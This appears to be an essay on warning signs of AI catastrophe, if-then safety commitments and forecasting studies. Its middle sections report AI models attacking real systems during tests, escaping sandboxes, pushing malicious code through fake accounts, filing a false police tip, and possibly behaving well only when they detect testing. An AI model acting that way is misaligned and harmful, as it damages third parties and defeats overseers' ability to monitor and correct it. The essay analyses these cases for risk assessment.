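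Yudkowsky's 2017 account of why people stay quiet also fits less well now. Someone who worried about extinction then might have feared looking ridiculous. By the autumn of 2026, 73% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned, and senior researchers at leading companies were publicly giving their own estimates of the risk. AI companies have a different reason not to act. A student who leaves a smoky room loses nothing if the others stay, but a company that stops training models may lose customers to competitors that continue. An alarm that everyone heard would remove the embarrassment, but companies would still face that risk of losing customers.

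### A message from space

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compares the arrival of advanced AI to that of a superior alien civilisation that gives a warning nobody could misunderstand. The aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell had made the same point in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, in which people told the aliens to call when they got here.

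The joke works because people would start preparing at once, even with decades to go and no idea what the aliens wanted. It is a good reply to someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming and is unconcerned only because it is far off. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because in the story the message removes any doubt about the arrival.

People build AI, so they can delay it, redesign it or stop, whereas they couldn't change when aliens already on their way to Earth would arrive or what they would be like. This makes preparation more worthwhile for AI than for aliens. Robin Hanson could also reply that researchers can study early versions of a machine, but would have to guess about the aliens until their ships came into view. The comparison matters less in 2026 than it did, because few people at the leading companies still think they have 30 years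 before advanced AI arrives.

### The case for checkpoints

People who expect a warning have a strong argument that doesn't depend on an agreed alarm. To take control from people and keep it, an AI system would have to break into well-defended computers, copy itself, get money, carry out plans over weeks or months, and hide all this from people looking for it. It would need all these abilities at once, but they are unlikely to arrive together. Systems with only some of them should try things and fail, and the ones that are bad at hiding should come first. Developers would see the failures and want to correct them, because customers don't want to buy software that attacks other people. People could then find faults in each generation of models before the next one arrived.

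Hanson's belief that most things go wrong on a small scale first is one version of this argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a shoplifting robot is another.

The argument depends on developers fixing the cause of a failure, not just the instances they can see. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 situations, and its developers find 80 of them and train the model to behave well in those. The developers will then see no more deception, whether the model has learned to be honest or has learned only to avoid deception that gets caught. In the first case, the model will mostly stop deceiving users in the other 20 situations too. In the second, it will continue, and a more capable successor may deceive users in even more.

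### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations.

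Claude had not escaped as OpenAI's models had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions for these hacking exercises told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude went on attacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and SecurityWeek reports that the model used it to get into a real security company's systems.

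Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious. Even if the four incidents took up ten transcripts, someone who read a million of the 481 million at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

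On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added more cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

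In the oddest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". The police had marked the tip as spam, so it didn't harm the investigation, but they called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

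Anthropic responded to the July discoveries by temporarily stopping some training and pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also commissioned METR to investigate. After the October cases, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). IANS reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

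So far, this supports the checkpoint argument. Models failed before they were capable of causing a catastrophe, and their developers found out and changed their practices. But Anthropic began looking only because a rival had admitted to something similar, and one failure stayed hidden for about seven months. In 2026, a company can release several new models in that time.

### Safe because they are weak

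In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had called the same kind of risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods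 would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, because of examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company with that power would be more likely to suppress criticism than praise, so there is little reason to think the review was too harsh.

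The reason for the low risk rating matters more than the rating itself, because these companies keep improving their models. A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe with every improvement, while one that is safe because its makers have aligned it could stay safe. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would not have learned the reason.

### Why people disagree about the incidents

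A warning sign is an event that should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the danger while there is still time to act. Whether the 2026 incidents qualify depends partly on what people think went wrong in them.

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's. In this view, engineers failed to isolate a dangerous test and could have prevented the harm with security methods they have had for 30 years. Claude's behaviour also has an innocent explanation, because it was told that the targets were simulated, and a person who trusted those instructions might have attacked them too.

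Anthropic tested that explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. This is the strongest evidence that better isolation would not have solved the whole problem. Anthropic also gives reasons for calm, noting that Claude kept to its assigned exercise, never hid what it had done, never coordinated with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop.

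XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models did better. The two organizations disagree over whether newer models did better because training has improved or because they can tell when they are being tested.

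The checkpoint argument depends almost entirely on how that disagreement is resolved. If training has improved, people saw a fault in a weak system and corrected it, so the checkpoint worked as expected. If the newer models behave well because they recognise tests, the fault may still be there and the checkpoint has stopped working. Test scores improve in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, or examine what happens inside the model when it behaves well.

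Both sides of the wider dispute expected incidents like these, so the incidents can't settle it. People who trust in checkpoints predict small failures that developers correct, while people who fear a catastrophe predict small failures until a system is capable of a large one. They disagree about what happens as models improve, and a few months of incidents is too short a record to tell who is right.

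People also disagree about what would be an adequate response. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks its methods can solve the problems, and that things look grim to anyone who thinks the problems go well beyond those methods. The first group sees a careful company finding its mistakes in 481 million transcripts, while the second sees that the most safety-conscious developer didn't know for months what its models had done.

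### Deciding before the evidence comes

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to act at all. The dilemma is worst when AI improves in jumps, because the evidence and the danger may then appear at almost the same time.

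Holden Karnofsky proposed a way around this problem in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer or government promises in advance to do Y if a model can do X. In his main example, X is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is making sure users can't easily get that help. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company.

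People who disagree about the danger can still agree to do Y if a model becomes able to do X. A sceptic who thinks no model will be able to do X expects never to have to do Y, while a worried person gets a commitment without having to wait until everyone is convinced. If people can measure whether a model can do X, the promise also gives them something like the agreed signal that Yudkowsky said was missing.

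A threshold has to sit some way below the dangerous level, because Y takes time to prepare and tests are only occasional. Let L be the time needed to get the protection ready, g the time between tests, and d the time in which the ability doubles. To be safe, the threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of

2^((L + g)/d)

If preparing takes a year, tests are three months apart and the doubling time is six months, the factor is about 6. If the doubling time falls to three months, the factor rises to 32. So if AI starts to speed up AI research, a threshold that left plenty of time when a company set it can become far too high.

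Some promises don't specify a condition that outsiders could check. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He may well mean it, but nobody outside the company could say which observation would make it stop, or notice if it had reached that point and carried on.

### One threshold followed through

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Its history in 2026 shows how an if-then commitment works under pressure.

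In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, and asked for measurements that would show trouble earlier.

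By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also included an updated version of the threshold. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but a promise is weaker if the company making it can rewrite it. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

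Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, and the company said it based its judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In May 2025, it had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. *Claude 4 You* defended that decision on the grounds that a company that might soon need the safeguards should already have them in place.

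A company is right to act on an expectation when a threshold is meant to give early warning. If it waits until it can observe the speed-up, the speed-up is already shortening the time it has left. The disadvantage is that outsiders can check a test result much more easily than an expectation. If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic may also have been about four months late by the observed standard, though early by its own account.

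On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

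This fits poorly with the usual checkpoint argument. The summer's visible failures led to short pauses and better-isolated tests, but by Amodei's account, a judgement about what was coming led to the longer delay. The incidents probably helped indirectly, since they were part of why he called for pacing in September.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

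A 14-day wait can gain more time than a six-week delay to a pretraining run. During the delay, researchers keep testing ideas with their best existing models, so the model they train in January will be better than the one they would have trained in November. The waiting period, by contrast, keeps each new model out of the research that would produce the next, and the lost time adds up. Amodei suggests that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months respectively, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

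All these figures are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and the people who built it favour a pause. The figures also measure only time. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the next model even if dangerous capabilities arrived just two days later than otherwise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the delay can hurt Anthropic and still give everyone else almost no extra time.

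How much warning people need depends on what they have to do with the time. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and thinks the work will take many years of slower development. On that view, even two years' warning would be too late, which is why he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and believes the right precautions can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards handle most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

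### Which signs would leave time to act?

The times in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has watched a superintelligence arrive.

| What people would observe | Who would see it | How much time would remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins a famous contest or proves a famous theorem | Everyone | Unknown; several such feats have passed without agreement |
| Employment or wages collapse | Everyone | Possibly none |
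| Models attack or deceive real people during tests | The developer, and others if it publishes | Perhaps a year or two, minus the months it takes to find out |
| AI makes AI research several times as fast | The developer and evaluators with inside access | Months to a few years, and less as research accelerates |
| Trends suggest that a model will soon cross a danger threshold | The developer and evaluators with inside access | As much as the margin below the dangerous level allows |
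| Models behave well only when they can tell they are in a test | Researchers who compare tests with real use or examine the model's workings | Unknown, and other tests become less reliable in the meantime |
| A model hides its abilities or secretly copies itself to avoid correction | Possibly nobody | Little or none |
| An AI system acting on its own causes a national disaster | Everyone | Years if the system is fairly weak, none if it is not |

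Most public signs are ambiguous or late. The more useful ones appear first inside a few companies, so a government that plans to wait for a warning has to make sure someone will pass it on. Since October, METR has had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators, and says the aim is for outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. But because of Anthropic's redactions, legislators who want to act on what METR found about the acceleration of Anthropic's research must take METR's word for it.

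When to act therefore depends on how long each precaution takes to prepare. If Amodei is right that powerful AI may be one or two years away, any precaution that takes longer than that is already late, probably including new laws, international inspections and much alignment research. People who think he is wrong by a decade could still want to start on the cheaper precautions that would be useful anyway, such as legal protection for whistleblowers. But a long halt would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small, so it makes more sense to tie it to a threshold, as long as governments set the threshold low enough, let outsiders check it, and negotiate the halt's terms before anyone reaches it.

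## Whose forecasts have held up, and what would change minds?

Anyone who sets a threshold, or decides when to start a precaution that takes a long time, has to rely on someone's forecast. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, recorded their estimates, and begun comparing those estimates with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

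The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups: experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion, team competition and cash prizes would lead the two groups to agree.

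The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which could be less deadly, they gave 12% and 2.13%. Hardly anyone changed their mind after months of argument. The gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons and disease, but the experts gave higher estimates of extinction from those too, so part of the disagreement may be about how to judge rare disasters in general.

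Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and couldn't absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. The institute designed a second study partly to test this.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. For the other side, the organisers looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were likely to put the risk above 10%, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between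 the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments at the end, so Alexander's explanation doesn't fit these people. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

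"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Machines ruling over eight billion comfortable people wouldn't count, so the sceptics' 0.12% is not an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to a takeover that left people alive.

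A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* saw the result as strong evidence against the case for concern, reasoning that an argument is probably no better than most long arguments about the future if intelligent people with a good forecasting record hear it and still come nowhere near its conclusion. This is a fair challenge, but its strength depends on how good those people are at forecasting AI.

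### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to be answered by 2030. A crux is useful only if both answers are plausible and learning the answer would change somebody's estimate.

The study gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The expected size of the change is

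0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The institute prefers a logarithmic score, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk while going from 15% to 18% does not. When an estimate moves from p to q, the score is

q log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For Alice this comes to 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no, so the expected score is

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

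If Alice could find out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the expected score would be 0.217. Her question scores about 2% of that, which was enough to rank it among the concerned group's best questions.

A second score measures whether an answer would bring two people's views closer together. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows how the answer would affect the views of a sceptic ("Blake" in the study) and a concerned participant ("Yael").

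| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of a yes and Yael 31.5%, which the institute combines into about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

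That gap is one point narrower than before. On the logarithmic scale, the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement, but only if evaluators found nothing. This is because a worrying finding would alarm Yael much more than Blake.

### What each side is waiting for

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. If the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, the median sceptic would raise theirs to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. A participant who trusts certain people's reasoning can assume that those people would change their minds only if something convincing had happened.

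Apart from that, the sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment, and its estimate of the risk would fall to 2% if there were a widely accepted solution in principle.

Economic growth would do little to settle the disagreement. If the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, the median member of each group would keep the same estimate. The participants also disagreed about how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought it would be higher, because AI would have to be very powerful. Eight thought it would be lower, partly because somebody would have to be controlling the AI, and four saw no difference. If people wait for mass automation before taking the risk seriously, some will probably still not see it as a warning.

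Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, and their answers can change with more thought. The concerned group gave a median of 37% when asked quickly what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. When they spent about an hour on the question, they gave 17%, which was below their starting point.

### Over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the sceptics thought that the difficulty of robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of hard tasks would keep people in charge for much longer. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

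The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a typical person rating their well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The totals are close, but the groups had different disasters in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately kill everyone before 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would use AI to make life miserable by then, for example through a surveillance state. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk of extinction high, so not all of them were unconcerned.

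### Checking the record

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had typically expected in 2035 and experts in 2030. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last three rows are standard tests of language models.

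| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the evidence is closer to a single test that favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the numbers in the last column would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four tests were independent.

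Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

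The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much they worried about existential risk from AI. This weakens the commenter's argument, because the superforecasters' good record came mostly from short-term political questions and did not carry over to AI. But the experts did badly on AI too, so the finding doesn't show that the people who worry are right.

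### The expert panel

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later, which suggests that the experts' dates were still too late, though it doesn't make 60% wrong. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

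Panellists have since raised their ratings of AI's likely importance slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same people nine months apart. They rated how important AI is likely to be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence was still 2050.

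The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the next survey, which asked about harm in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, so superforecasters don't dismiss every danger from AI. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released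 them.

The most recent of these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So the typical expert thinks rapid progress would add ten years of life and eight percentage points of catastrophic risk. That gain is far smaller than the one in Nick Bostrom's argument for hurrying, in which people live 1,400 years.

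The institute reported that the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a forum post, points out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would give the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance.

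### Which cruxes have been settled?

The table compares several of the 2023 questions with events up to December 2026. The third column gives each group's median estimate of the risk if the answer turned out to be yes.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned, sceptics) | Risk if yes (concerned, sceptics) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Yes |
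| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Open |
| Developers disable an expensive model after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | Arguable |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 0.2% | Open |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | Open, but unlikely |

The mathematics question is the clearest case, since the Riemann hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. The concerned group had thought this outcome less likely than the sceptics did, so they underestimated AI too. By both groups' own accounts, the outcome should hardly change anyone's mind, since the median sceptic considered it uninformative and the median concerned participant would be only slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened.

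The answer to the shutdown question is debatable because the question counted hacking as a form of power-seeking. Models hacked real systems in 2026, and Anthropic paused some training in response, but pausing training is not the same as disabling a model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on a live leaderboard. It argues against trusting studies that claim AI has caught up, because they mostly test models on past events whose outcomes may have leaked into the data.

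The five alignment researchers include Paul Christiano, who has become more worried, and Nate Soares, who was still warning audiences about extinction in March 2026. So the other three would probably all have to halve their estimates.

### People who moved

Christiano had long expected a gradual and manageable takeoff but now sees a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. Dwarkesh Patel sharply shortened his timeline during 2026 because of AI's sudden success in mathematics, the kind of event that the study's participants had called uninformative. He expects that success to spread to AI research.

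Dario Amodei now supports slowing AI development. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because only current models show the faults that researchers need to study. Arvind Narayanan's views have changed less, but he takes recursive self-improvement more seriously than he did in 2025.

These four all came to expect faster progress or favour more caution, but people who become alarmed during a public alarm get more attention than people who calm down. The concerned participants of 2023 became less worried when governments began to respond, although they had said beforehand that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates. People therefore seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds.

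### Do failed predictions count?

As with Steven Pinker's record, a wrong forecast about what AI can do should count against a view of the danger only as far as that view depends on AI being weak. For a sceptic whose main argument is that superintelligence is far away, such a mistake matters a great deal. Suppose she gives a 2% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050, a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does, and none otherwise. Her estimate is then

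0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

If recent progress persuades her that the chance of superintelligence by 2050 is 40%, her estimate should rise twentyfold, to 2%. A sceptic who already expected superintelligence by 2050, but thinks killing everyone would be nearly impossible, has no reason to change their estimate.

The forecasts of people worried about AI should be judged too. Blake compared their scenarios to the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. A failed forecast should count against the forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave it. Someone who said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, should have lowered that estimate only to about 19% by the end of 2026. But a forecaster who had said catastrophe was almost certain by then should have lost nearly all credibility.

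Even a quiet decade would settle little. Evan Hubinger gives extinction within ten years a chance of more than 10%. If he had said exactly 10% and a sceptic had said 0.1%, ten years without extinction would favour the sceptic by only

0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 to 1

If no catastrophe occurs, the sceptic would have been right, but so would anyone who put the risk at 10%, since they also thought that outcome more likely. Smaller predictions with earlier dates are a better test, provided that people revise their views in light of the results. If evaluators find no sign by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate and evade shutdown, the median concerned participant expects to lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23%. That is a very small change after seven years without evidence of one of the main abilities they fear.
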